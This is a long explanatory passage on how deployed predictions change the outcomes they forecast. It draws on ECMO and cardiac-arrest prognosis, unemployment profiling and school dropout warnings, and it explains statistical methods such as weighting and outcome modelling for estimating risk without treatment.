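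A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, the hospital therefore refuses ECMO to such patients, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the predicted chance of survival for similar patients falls to 0%.

If 4% of these patients survived without ECMO, the retrained model would predict 4% survival, which is still below the cut-off, so the hospital would continue to exclude them. Even if better machines had raised their survival with ECMO to 25%, the hospital would have no record of it because none of these patients received the treatment.

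The retrained model would also pass the usual checks. It predicts that excluded patients will die, and they do. It is well calibrated because the hospital's policy is no longer changing.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) warns that a system that learns from the results of its own decisions could worsen this problem, and suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. In the ECMO example, this would stop the prediction from falling to 0% but leave it at the old 9%, so the hospital would still exclude the same patients. Reweighting the records would not show how those patients would do with ECMO today.

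### Evidence from intensive care

The radiotherapy centre and the ECMO programme are both invented, but doctors do limit treatment based on prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score, which doctors use in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. Its use doesn't by itself show that anyone has been harmed.

Better evidence comes from patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest or a brain injury. Doctors usually make these predictions by interpreting test results, not by using a deployed machine-learning model, but the predictions can confirm themselves in the same way. *Burying our mistakes* (2020) reports that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. It also cites studies in which doctors were much more likely to limit treatment when they thought the chance of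 survival was low, for example below 10%. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* (2024) reports that 29% of patients with a serious head injury at two Dutch trauma centres died in hospital, 71% of them after doctors withdrew treatment.

These figures do not show that the prognoses were wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021) explains why errors are hard to find, using the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors and family agree to end treatment because the tests suggest severe brain damage. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can find out after he has died.

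#### Expert reviews of patients who died

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 patients at a hospital in Pittsburgh, of whom 1,431 died after doctors withdrew treatment, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts from a panel of 38 reviewed each of these deaths, and each expert separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

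| Estimated chance of recovery | Deaths where at least one expert gave this estimate | Deaths where all the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| At least 5% | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| At least 10% | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The 63.8% figure includes every case in which even one expert saw a 1% chance of recovery. All the experts saw a chance of 10% or more in only 18 cases. They also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and their experience includes many patients whose treatment was stopped early. The study shows that specialists often disagree about which patients could recover, but it can't show how many would have recovered if treatment had continued.

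#### Comparison with countries that rarely withdraw treatment

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, used observed outcomes. They took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment at least partly because they expected a poor neurological outcome. They looked for similar patients in South Korean and Italian studies, where doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment, matching them on factors such as age, how long the heart had stopped, and how many of the warning signs in European guidelines each patient had. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities six months later.

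The result depended on the number of warning signs. Among patients with at least two, none had a good outcome, even where treatment continued. Of the matched patients whose treatment continued, 15% in South Korea and 25% in Italy survived, all with severe disability. For this group, a poor prognosis seems to have been correct rather than self-fulfilling.

When the researchers matched patients regardless of how many warning signs they had, at most one of the 298 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment (0.3%) had a good outcome, compared with 18% of the matched South Korean patients and 26% of the matched Italian patients. Nobody with two or more signs had a good outcome, so the good outcomes were all in patients with one sign or none, whose prognosis the guidelines treat as uncertain.

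This is the best evidence that some poor prognoses after cardiac arrest are self-fulfilling, but the gap probably overstates the effect. Doctors may have withdrawn treatment because of signs of brain damage that the matching didn't include. The researchers also found matches for only 60% of the patients in the South Korean comparison and 33% in the Italian one.

The researchers also matched all eligible patients, including those whose treatment never stopped, and found that about 31% to 32% had a good outcome in both kinds of hospital. Stopping treatment could still have prevented some recoveries. If 18% of the 497 patients would have recovered well with continued treatment, losing those recoveries would lower the overall rate in the trials by only about three percentage points, and better care in other respects could have offset that.

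#### Patients whose treatment continued

Other studies support the finding that several bad signs together reliably predict a poor outcome. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 German patients who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. None of the 33 had shown two or more unfavourable test results within the first 14 days.

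Single test results were less reliable. In the first week, 5 of 29 patients who later recovered well had no pupil or corneal reflexes, a standard sign of a poor outlook. A doctor who relied on that sign alone could have stopped treating them. Even two bad results might wrongly predict a poor outcome for a few per cent of patients who would recover well, because the study had too few good recoveries (33) to rule this out. The researchers excluded 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment early, but these patients' test results resembled those of the patients who did badly.

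*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (2021) describes patients who stayed on treatment despite poor test results and left hospital still unconscious. The researchers followed them over the long term and found no unexpected recoveries.

#### Training a model when outcomes are missing

Anyone who trains a model on hospital records has to decide how to count patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) tests how much this choice matters. In its sample of 2,676 cardiac-arrest patients, 61.7% died after withdrawal, so nobody knows whether those patients would have recovered. The paper compares ten ways of handling the missing outcomes, some based on past decisions and others on experts' estimates.

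The resulting models were about equally accurate for patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%. A hospital with a 10% cut-off could therefore continue or stop a patient's treatment depending on which model it used, with nothing in its records to justify that choice. The researchers built these models for a study, so the disagreement did not affect anyone's care, but a hospital that trained only one model would never see such a disagreement.

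### Prognosis or expected benefit

The case for rationing by prognosis starts with scarcity. During a pandemic, a ventilator given to someone who will die anyway is unavailable to someone it could save. Treatment can also cause suffering. Lagebrant and colleagues write that withdrawing life support aims to avoid further harm and save limited resources for patients who can recover. They found that more patients survived with severe disability where treatment continued.

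The reply is that a treatment should go to the people it helps most, who may not be the people most likely to survive. A treatment's expected benefit is the patient's chance of survival with it minus the chance without it. Suppose two patients need the only available ECMO machine. One has a 70% chance of survival with it and 65% without it. The other has a 9% chance with it and none without it. Choosing the first patient in 100 such cases would save five lives on average, and choosing the second would save nine.

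Balcarcel and colleagues make the same point with two patients at high risk of death. ECMO may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a heart transplant, but worthwhile for someone who has had a stem-cell transplant.

Ranking patients by prognosis or by benefit gives the same order when all of them would die without the treatment, because their whole chance of survival comes from it. A very low prognosis also limits the possible benefit. If a patient has a 9% chance of survival with ECMO, the treatment cannot add more than nine percentage points. A hospital with too few machines could reasonably decide that this is too little, provided the prediction is correct and other candidates would gain more.

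This defence works only for predictions of survival with the treatment. After the hospital has excluded transplant patients for five years, its retrained model predicts their survival without ECMO, and a prediction of 0% is no longer evidence of how much ECMO would help. The defence is also weak for the radiotherapy centre, because a 40% chance of survival with treatment can include a large benefit. In the invented figures, half of that chance came from the treatment.

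If radiotherapy does not help patients with slow-growing tumours, the centre could have treated only those with fast-growing ones. This would have halved the number of people exposed to side effects, as the experts wanted, without losing any of the 500 survivors. To choose that policy, the centre would have needed to estimate each group's survival with and without radiotherapy, but its own records covered only patients who had received it.

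## Risk scores for job seekers and school pupils

Employment offices and schools also use risk scores to decide who gets help. A model predicts who is likely to stay unemployed or leave school without a diploma, and a caseworker or teacher sees the score and decides what to offer. The score can change the outcome only if somebody acts on it and the help works.

### Profiling for long-term unemployment

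Many public employment services estimate how likely each newly registered job seeker is to become long-term unemployed, a practice known as profiling. Genin and Zezulka's *Prediction, Projection and Performativity* describes a typical system, which calculates a risk score from a person's education, employment history and gender. A caseworker then uses the score to assign the person to a programme such as job training.

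The same score can support opposite policies. Flanders gives priority to people at high risk. An Austrian plan instead directs most of its help to people in the middle, and gives only limited support to those with good prospects over the next six months or poor prospects over the next two years. Its supporters argue that this is efficient, because people with good prospects will probably find work anyway and helping those with the worst prospects may not be worth the cost. Critics would rather help the worst-off, and fear that the plan will deepen inequalities.

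Whether a high risk score defeats or fulfils itself depends on the policy. In an invented example, an office has records of 200 high-risk people, half of whom took a course that cuts the risk of long-term unemployment from 60% to 40%. Of the whole group, 50% became long-term unemployed, so a model trained on these records predicts 100 cases among the next 200 similar people.

| What the office does for the next 200 people | Long-term unemployed | Effect of the score |
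|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the course | 80 | Self-defeating |
| Gives no one the course | 120 | Self-fulfilling |
| Gives half of them the course, as before | 100 | None |

As with the radiotherapy model, the prediction stays accurate only if the office carries on as before.

Genin and Zezulka describe a form of self-fulfilling prediction that is harder to notice. Some people may have a high risk because caseworkers used to send people like them to the least effective programmes. If the office then withholds better programmes from high-risk people, they do badly again and the score looks correct. Genin and Zezulka argue that this could happen, but do not measure how often it does.

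Caseworkers can also ignore the score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that building social preferences into a prediction could backfire, because officials who don't share those preferences might ignore it. Even a caseworker who trusts the score may have no places left to offer on a useful course.

### From a few job centres to the whole country

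An employment service would probably test a new model in a few offices before using it everywhere. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what the service can learn from such a trial about wider use. The trial offices give some job seekers training because of their scores, which changes the data the service uses to retrain its model. When the service introduces the model nationally, the model also affects job seekers elsewhere, possibly in a different way.

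The paper's main results are upper limits on how much worse a model could do in the whole population than in the trial, or than the best model of its kind. One part of the limit comes from sampling and shrinks as more people take part. Another depends on the share of people whose data change after the predictions. In the paper's German calculations, this part grows with the square root of that share, so it doubles when the share quadruples. Adding participants does not reduce it if the share stays the same, and retraining on the changed data can increase it.

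Rodemann and colleagues therefore advise using the original model, trained before anyone had responded, and using the trial to estimate how many people elsewhere will respond. In their worst case, predictions are right in the trial but wrong everywhere else. This could happen if the trial offices gave high-risk people no useful help, while offices in the rest of the country gave them training that worked.

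To illustrate the bounds, the researchers used a 2% sample of German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. They made two calculations about people who lost their jobs in 2012.

| | Calculation from recorded changes | Calculation with simulated training |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60,147 | 41,585 |
| Period after job loss | 14 days | 60 days |
| Observed | 1,816 people (3%) had a change in at least one recorded fact | Personal records and who was still unemployed |
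| Assumed or modelled | That the changes were responses to a model's scores | Who received training, that it always worked, and how the rest of Germany responded |

No job centre had used the model's scores for these people. The 1,816 changes are real but could have many causes, such as someone finding work without help. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise an illustration and note that a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. The model was also weak, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.65.

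The researchers calculate from the recorded changes, with 95% confidence, that the model's average error in the population is at most 0.3 higher than its error in the changed sample. They measure error by logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. A model that gave everybody a 50% risk would have a loss of 0.69, so 0.3 is a wide margin. The correct limit may be higher, because putting the constants listed in the appendix into the paper's formula gives about 1.

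In the simulation, the service trains between 1% and 50% of job seekers, starting with those at highest risk, and everyone it trains finds work. The limit rises as the service trains more people, which the paper presents as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. But a higher limit doesn't show that the error increased. By the paper's formula, the part of the limit that comes from people's responses is 5.6 when the service trains 1% of job seekers and about 40 when it trains half. The restrictions on the model already keep its loss below about 5.3, so these limits don't exclude any loss the model could have.

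The bounds also rely on the people in the trial being a random sample of the population. A trial held only in Bavaria, one of the paper's examples, would not meet this condition if job seekers there differ from those elsewhere in Germany. A trial in randomly chosen job centres would come closer. The study gives an employment service good reason for caution when extrapolating from a trial, but it cannot show whether profiling helps anyone, because it assumes that the training works.

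### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin has better evidence on whether scores lead to useful help. Its Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. It predicted each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, family income, race and school size. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list twice a year that marked each pupil green (low risk), yellow (moderate risk) or red (high risk).

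School counsellors mainly used the list to decide which new high-school pupils to look at first. The department recommended starting with the red group, about 11% of pupils, but did not require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that schools had no set rules for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. Researchers can therefore see Wisconsin pupils' scores and later outcomes, but not how schools acted on the scores.

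*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 pupils who received scores in eighth grade, at about age 13, and whose later results were known. The scores ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the green group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the yellow group and under 70% of the red group.

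The predicted probabilities were much too pessimistic. White pupils with a predicted 35% chance of graduating, and non-White pupils with a predicted 60% chance, both graduated about 80% of the time. Successful help would also make predictions look too pessimistic, but these gaps of 45 and 20 percentage points are far larger than any effect the researchers found. The errors also meant that a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

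#### Measuring the effect of a red label

To test whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. DEWS gave a red label to most pupils whose predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5%. A pupil at 75.4% would typically get a red label and one at 75.6% a yellow label, although the two were almost identical. If pupils just below the cut-off graduate more often than those just above it, the label is the likely cause.

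The researchers compared 1,888 pupils within one percentage point of the line, in districts that had logged on to the system at least once a year. They estimated that a red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and that a yellow label instead of a green one raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

The warnings may therefore have been self-defeating, as the department intended, or they may have had no effect. An effect of five points would matter, since it is roughly the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so if the estimate held for the whole red group, about 340 more pupils per grade would graduate on time. But the interval runs from about 140 fewer to about 830 more.

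If the list led a school to help its red and yellow pupils equally, both groups could benefit, but the design would miss this because no difference would appear at the line. The results also do not show what happened to pupils far below the line, who may need more help than a counsellor can arrange.

### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all available facts and another only on facts about pupils' surroundings, such as school size, average test scores and district income. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11% each model ranked most likely to drop out.

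| | All facts | School and district facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

If help raises each of these pupils' chances of graduating by five percentage points, helping either group of 4,400 produces 220 extra graduates. Perdomo and colleagues therefore conclude that choosing pupils by school and district would work as well as using individual scores.

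The conclusion depends on help being equally effective for both groups. By these percentages, about 1,700 pupils in the group chosen with all the facts did not graduate on time, compared with about 1,400 in the group chosen by school and district. If help instead prevented one in ten of these failures, it would produce about 170 extra graduates in the first group and 140 in the second. But it could also produce more extra graduates in the second group, because those pupils have better attendance and test scores and may need less help to graduate.

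Choosing by school and district also overlooks struggling pupils in successful districts. About 10% of the test pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were outside the school-based group. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these pupils attend schools with more resources and fewer pupils at risk, so staff are more likely to have time for them.

A warning about a whole school suggests different kinds of help, such as smaller classes or better buildings. In The Markup (2023), Perdomo called this a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Finding those schools does not require a sophisticated model, and the researchers conclude that it is harder to find help that reliably changes pupils' lives. They warn that the result may not apply to places such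 as New York City, because it depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts are divided by income.

### When a warning changes nothing

Transport predictions affect outcomes more directly than risk scores do. A passenger who sees a crowding display can walk to another carriage, which immediately changes how full both carriages are. A counsellor's list of at-risk pupils changes a pupil's chance of graduating only if somebody offers help, the pupil accepts it, and it addresses the reason the pupil is struggling. Without effective help, the outcome is the same whatever the forecast, so an accurate forecast stays accurate.

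A trial in Guatemala separated the value of the prediction from the value of advice about how to help. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, randomly divided 4,000 primary schools into four equal groups:

- Schools in one group received a half-day training session for staff and a short guide on keeping pupils in education.
- Another group also received a list of the sixth-grade pupils most likely to drop out.
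- A further group received the training, the list and monthly reminders.
- The control group received nothing.

Overall, the programme reduced dropout between primary and secondary school by 1.3 percentage points, from roughly 36%. The reduction was between 1.1 and 1.5 points in each of the three groups, so adding the list made no detectable difference. The model behind the list could identify 82% of the pupils who would drop out, whereas school staff had officially flagged fewer than 5% of those who left. However, flagging a pupil created extra paperwork, so staff may have recognised more at-risk pupils than they reported.

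This trial is the clearest evidence that a good prediction can add little, but it has weaknesses. Some schools assigned to the programme did not take part fully, and some control schools received parts of it, which would make any effect harder to detect. The programme schools also started with a dropout rate about two percentage points higher than that of the control schools, despite random assignment. The researchers corrected for this using earlier years' data, so the result depends partly on that correction.

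*Do Early Warning Systems Work?*, from Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research, suggests why warnings sometimes fail. It describes a system in Pasco County, Florida, that flags pupils after 7 absences and again after 18. Each flag prompts teachers and social workers to contact the family and stress the importance of attending school.

Yusuf Canbolat compared pupils on either side of these cut-offs. Among pupils who had reached the higher cut-off, those from better-off families improved their attendance by 1 to 2 percentage points, but low-income pupils did not improve, according to KQED's *Early warning systems fall short in combating absenteeism at school*. Canbolat told Education Week (2024) that low-income pupils are more likely to miss school because they have a job, look after siblings, or lack health care or reliable transport. A phone call about the importance of school does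 not solve those problems. The system did not record why pupils were absent, so staff had little guidance on what else to try.

Marcia Davis, who has evaluated similar systems in several states, told Education Week that staff usually already know about the pupils with several warning signs. A prediction about those pupils gives a teacher nothing new to act on. She thinks the systems can help when coaches work with teachers to find pupils who are struggling less visibly.

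A warning sent directly to the person at risk doesn't require a teacher to act, but the person still has to be able to use it. *Keeping an Eye on Students* (Berens, Henao and colleagues, 2026) examines a German university that emailed warnings to students with a high predicted risk of dropping out. On average, the emails had no significant effect. Some students who had been active in their studies registered for up to two fewer exams and got slightly better grades, while inactive students did not respond. In degree programmes with a fixed structure, the probability of dropping out rose slightly, so the warning may have been self-fulfilling for some students.

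More intensive help does not guarantee a better result. In *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*, Dee, Gibbs and colleagues report a randomised trial of an established, comprehensive support programme for 2,528 pupils in two disadvantaged urban school districts. The programme's overall effect on graduation was small and not statistically significant, although both the results and the way staff ran the programme varied between the districts and over time. A district that relied on this programme could correctly identify every future dropout and still see little change in its graduation rate.

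## What a deployed prediction should be compared with

The deployed predictions described so far differ in who acts on them, how soon their outcomes appear, and whether anyone can observe what happens without them.

| Prediction | Who reads it | Effect on the outcome | When the outcome appears | Can anyone see the outcome without the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding display | Passengers | Fullest carriage may become less full | Minutes | Yes, by switching the display off |
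| Navigation app | Drivers | A road forecast to be clear fills up | Minutes to hours | Hardly, because a company can change its own routing but drivers still have other apps |
| Sepsis alert | Nurses and doctors | Shock less likely, recorded sepsis more likely | Hours to days | Yes, on wards where the software runs silently |
| Prognosis used to withhold treatment | Doctors | Death more likely if the treatment would have helped | Days to months | Only where doctors continue treatment despite a poor prognosis |
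| Unemployment risk score | Caseworkers | Depends on who gets the useful courses | Months to years | Yes, in offices that don't use the scores |
| School dropout warning | Counsellors | Dropout slightly less likely, or no change | Four to five years | Yes, in schools without the warnings |

The last column refers to groups because nobody can observe the same patient on the same night both with and without an alert. Any estimate of what would have happened therefore relies on other people or other days.

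### Four questions that one accuracy figure confuses

In the earlier sepsis example, a model estimated a 40% risk of septic shock for each of 200 patients. Staff treated 150 of them early, and 50 of the 200 went into shock instead of 80. The estimate was accurate as a prediction of what would happen without early treatment, but too high as a prediction of what did happen, which was shock in 25% of patients.

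| Question | Answer for the 200 patients | What it says about the prediction of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Was the forecast right after people reacted? | 25% went into shock | 15 points too high |
| What would have happened with no reaction? | 40% would have gone into shock | Correct |
| What would happen under each possible action? | 40% without early treatment, 20% with it | Correct but incomplete |
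| Did publishing it improve matters? | 30 fewer people went into shock | Useful |

A passenger choosing a train carriage needs to know how full it will be once everyone else has seen the forecast. The train operator should therefore compare its forecast with the load after passengers react, and a navigation company should compare its predicted arrival times with those after drivers react. A hospital planning its intensive care beds also needs a forecast that accounts for how staff respond to alerts, because a patient who avoids shock thanks to an alert may not need a bed.

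A nurse who receives an alert has to decide whether to act, so she needs to know the patient's risk if nobody acts. That prediction shouldn't be compared with recorded outcomes, because successful treatment prevents the predicted outcome and makes a valid model look poor, as *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out.

Deciding who should get a scarce or harmful treatment, such as ECMO or radiotherapy, or a place on a training course requires a prediction under each possible action. The risk without treatment shows who is in danger but not whom the treatment would help. A train operator's possible actions are the forecasts it could display, so it needs the response function, which gives the outcome under each forecast.

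Anyone deciding whether to keep a system running needs to know whether it improves outcomes, which accuracy doesn't measure. Wisconsin's dropout predictions were far too pessimistic but may have helped some pupils. Guatemala's model identified most future dropouts, but its list made no detectable difference.

### Estimating the risk without treatment

A hospital can estimate the risk without early treatment from the patients who didn't get it. In the example, 20 of the 50 untreated patients went into shock, which matches the model's prediction of 40%. But this check is valid only if the untreated patients were typical of all 200, as they would tend to be if staff had chosen at random whom to treat.

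Staff usually treat sicker patients first. Suppose half of the 200 patients have low blood pressure and a 60% risk of shock without early treatment, and the other half have a 20% risk. The average risk is still 40%, and early treatment still halves each patient's risk.

| | Low blood pressure | Normal blood pressure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Shock among those treated early | 27 of 90 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 33 of 150 (22%) |
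| Shock among the others | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

Only 28% of the untreated patients go into shock, so a correct prediction of 40% looks much too high. The treatment halves the risk but seems to reduce it only from 28% to 22%.

*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes three common ways of handling treatment that can mislead doctors in this way. Developers may ignore treatment, restrict the data to patients with a particular treatment status, or add treatment to the model's inputs. In this example, ignoring treatment gives a risk of 23.5% (47 of 200), and using only untreated patients gives 28%. A model with treatment but not blood pressure as an input would give the misleading risks of 28% without treatment and 22% with it.

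#### Weighting

Weighting makes the untreated patients resemble the whole group. It has three steps:

1. Use the records to estimate each patient's chance of going untreated. This is 10% for patients with low blood pressure and 40% for the others.
2. Give each untreated patient a weight of 1 divided by that chance. An untreated patient with low blood pressure gets a weight of 10 and so stands for ten such patients. Each of the others gets a weight of 2.5.
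3. Leave out the treated patients and calculate the weighted share who went into shock.

$$\frac{6 \times 10 + 8 \times 2.5}{10 \times 10 + 40 \times 2.5} = \frac{80}{200} = 40\%$$

The result is correct, but much of it depends on ten people. If one more of them had gone into shock, the estimate would have been 45%.

#### Outcome modelling

Outcome modelling estimates the risk for each kind of untreated patient and then applies it to everyone of that kind. Untreated patients have a 60% risk with low blood pressure and a 20% risk without it. In 100 patients of each kind, these risks give 60 + 20 = 80 cases, or 40% again.

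The hospital can do the same with the treated patients, whose risks of 30% and 10% give 40 cases among 200 patients, or 20%. It then has a prediction under intervention for each kind of patient, which is an estimate of what would happen if staff took a stated action or none. Early treatment would prevent 30 cases of shock per 100 patients with low blood pressure, compared with 10 per 100 of the others.

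With only two kinds of patient, the two methods always agree. Real records contain dozens of facts about each patient, and few patients match on all of them, so researchers fit a statistical model to estimate the chance of treatment for one method and the outcome for the other. The methods can then disagree if one of those models is wrong.

#### What both methods assume

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, set out three assumptions behind both methods:

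- **No hidden reasons for treatment.** Among patients with the same recorded facts, those whom staff treated and those whom they didn't must have had the same underlying risk. If the hospital had not recorded blood pressure, both methods would give 28%.
- **Some untreated patients of every kind.** If staff had treated all 100 patients with low blood pressure, step 2 would require dividing by zero, and there would be no untreated outcomes to model.
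- **A well-defined treatment without interference.** "Early treatment" should not mean antibiotics for one patient and only fluids for another, and treating one patient should not change another's outcome.

Interference rules out using these methods driver by driver for a navigation app, which is why Google's experiment switched whole cities.

The same weights can correct a model's measured error, AUC or calibration. Boyer and colleagues prove that this works even if the prediction model is poor, provided the assumptions hold and the model used for the correction is right. The correction can also use more facts than the prediction does, so a hospital could adjust for 50 facts when testing an alert that uses ten.

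### How well the corrections work

Researchers can test these methods on simulated patients, whose outcomes without treatment they know. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) simulated groups of 1,000 patients in which half received a treatment that halved the odds of a bad outcome. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The ratio in the table is observed cases divided by predicted cases, so 1 is correct.

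| Who gets treated | True values | Ignoring treatment | Leaving out treated patients | Weighting, then leaving out treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients more often | Ratio 1.00, AUC 0.67 | 0.76, 0.63 | 1.01, 0.65 | 1.00, 0.66 |
| Almost everyone with a risk above 18% | Ratio 1.00, AUC 0.67 | 0.72, 0.59 | 1.01, 0.60 | 0.98, 0.57 |
| Sicker patients more often, with a strong unrecorded cause | Ratio 1.00, AUC 0.62 | 0.76, 0.61 | 0.39, 0.57 | 0.38, 0.57 |

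Weighting works well in the first row, where its assumptions hold. When staff follow a strict cut-off, the few untreated high-risk patients get enormous weights. The ratio still averages 0.98, but it varies widely between simulations, and the AUC is worse than if the researchers had ignored treatment. Weighting performs worst when a strong cause is unrecorded. The weighted analysis then finds only 38% of the predicted cases, even though the model is correct on average.

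This matters for deployed alerts because an alert with a threshold encourages staff to follow a strict cut-off. The more faithfully they follow it, the less evidence the records contain about how high-risk patients fare without treatment.

A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. It starts from the outcome model and uses the weights to correct that model's errors, so it is right in large samples if either supporting model is right. In a simulation by Boyer and colleagues, the true AUC without treatment was 0.784 and the uncorrected estimate was 0.742. Weighting with a faulty model of treatment gave 0.762, while the doubly robust estimate gave 0.782. But this method does not protect against a cause that is missing from the records.

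#### Statins and heart disease

Boyer and colleagues also applied the methods to 4,149 people in a long-running American heart study. American guidelines recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, for certain people whose ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke without statins is above 7.5%. But some people in the study began taking statins during follow-up, so a model trained on the recorded outcomes tends to underestimate people's risk without statins.

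The researchers compared an ordinary model with one that used weighting to predict the risk without statins. The ordinary model had the smaller average squared error on recorded outcomes, 0.069 against 0.072. But the weighted model had the smaller error, 0.087 against 0.090, when they used a doubly robust method to estimate what the error would have been if nobody had taken statins.

The ordinary check therefore seems to favour the wrong model for deciding who should start statins. But the evidence is weak, because neither gap was larger than the standard errors of the estimates. The three correction methods also gave estimates of the ordinary model's error that ranged from 0.086 to 0.109, which suggests that at least one of the supporting models was wrong.

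#### Waiting for a liver

Treatment can also begin long after the prediction. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, studied 43,190 people who joined the American liver transplant waiting list between 2014 and 2019. To estimate the risk without a transplant, they ended each patient's follow-up at transplant and gave more weight to similar patients who were still waiting.

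The average predicted risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, was 54.1% over three years without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The model ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant, with a concordance index (a version of the AUC that allows for the timing of events) of 0.75. The index was only 0.56 for risk after a transplant.

Predicted risks after a transplant also varied little. By these estimates, the patients at highest risk without a transplant would generally gain the most from one, so ranking patients by untreated risk would come close to ranking them by benefit. Establishing this required predicting risk both with and without a transplant.

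Keogh and Van Geloven also ran simulations that deliberately broke the method's assumptions. In 58 of 64 comparisons, weighting was still less biased than using only the patients who had followed the treatment plan. This is consistent with the failures that Pajouheshnia and colleagues found, because leaving out treated patients without weighting also failed badly in those cases.

### Learning the effect of the prediction itself

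Weighting and outcome modelling estimate the effect of a treatment. A developer planning to replace a model also needs to know how outcomes would change if people received different predictions. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang ask whether past data can reveal this if they include the predictions people received. The quantity they want is:

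$$M(x,\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid X = x,\ do(\hat{Y} = \hat{y})\,\right]$$

This is the average outcome $Y$ for people with recorded facts $x$ if someone set their prediction to $\hat{y}$. The $do$ distinguishes setting a prediction from observing the one the model gave.

The method trains a second model with the recorded facts and the old model's prediction as inputs, then gives this second model the new model's predictions instead. But most models are deterministic, so people with the same recorded facts always get the same prediction, and the data never show what a different prediction would have done. Similarly, if a ward treats every patient with low blood pressure, its data don't show what would have happened to those patients without treatment.

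Suppose each missed payment directly adds 10 percentage points to a borrower's risk of default, and the higher interest rate that follows a bad score adds half of the published risk. The lender's model publishes a risk of 20 points per missed payment, so a borrower with two missed payments has a published risk of 40%. The true risk is also 40%, with 20 points coming directly from the missed payments and 20 from the higher interest rate. The model is perfectly accurate, but three explanations fit its data equally well.

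| Explanation | Risk of default if the lender publishes 40% | If it publishes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and the score both matter (true) | 40% | 30% |
| Only missed payments matter | 40% | 40% |
| Only the score matters | 40% | 20% |

More data from the same model would not help, because every borrower with two missed payments would have a published risk of 40%. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that a deterministic model creates this problem in general, and describe three situations in which it can be solved.

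The simplest source of comparison is a model with some randomness in its predictions. If the lender had published 30% for some borrowers with two missed payments, 35% of them would have defaulted, a rate that only the true explanation predicts. Some systems already add random noise to protect privacy. But a lender that randomised its scores would in effect be assigning interest rates by chance, which regulation is likely to prevent.

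A second situation is when the model's formula is more complicated than the direct link between facts and outcomes. If default risk rises in a straight line with missed payments but the published score follows a curve, any curve in the default rate must come from the score. This requires knowing that the direct link is a straight line. If it isn't, the method will attribute to the score an effect it doesn't have.

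Cut-offs can also separate the two effects, as with Wisconsin's red and yellow labels, but the estimate applies only near the cut-off unless the label has the same effect on everyone.

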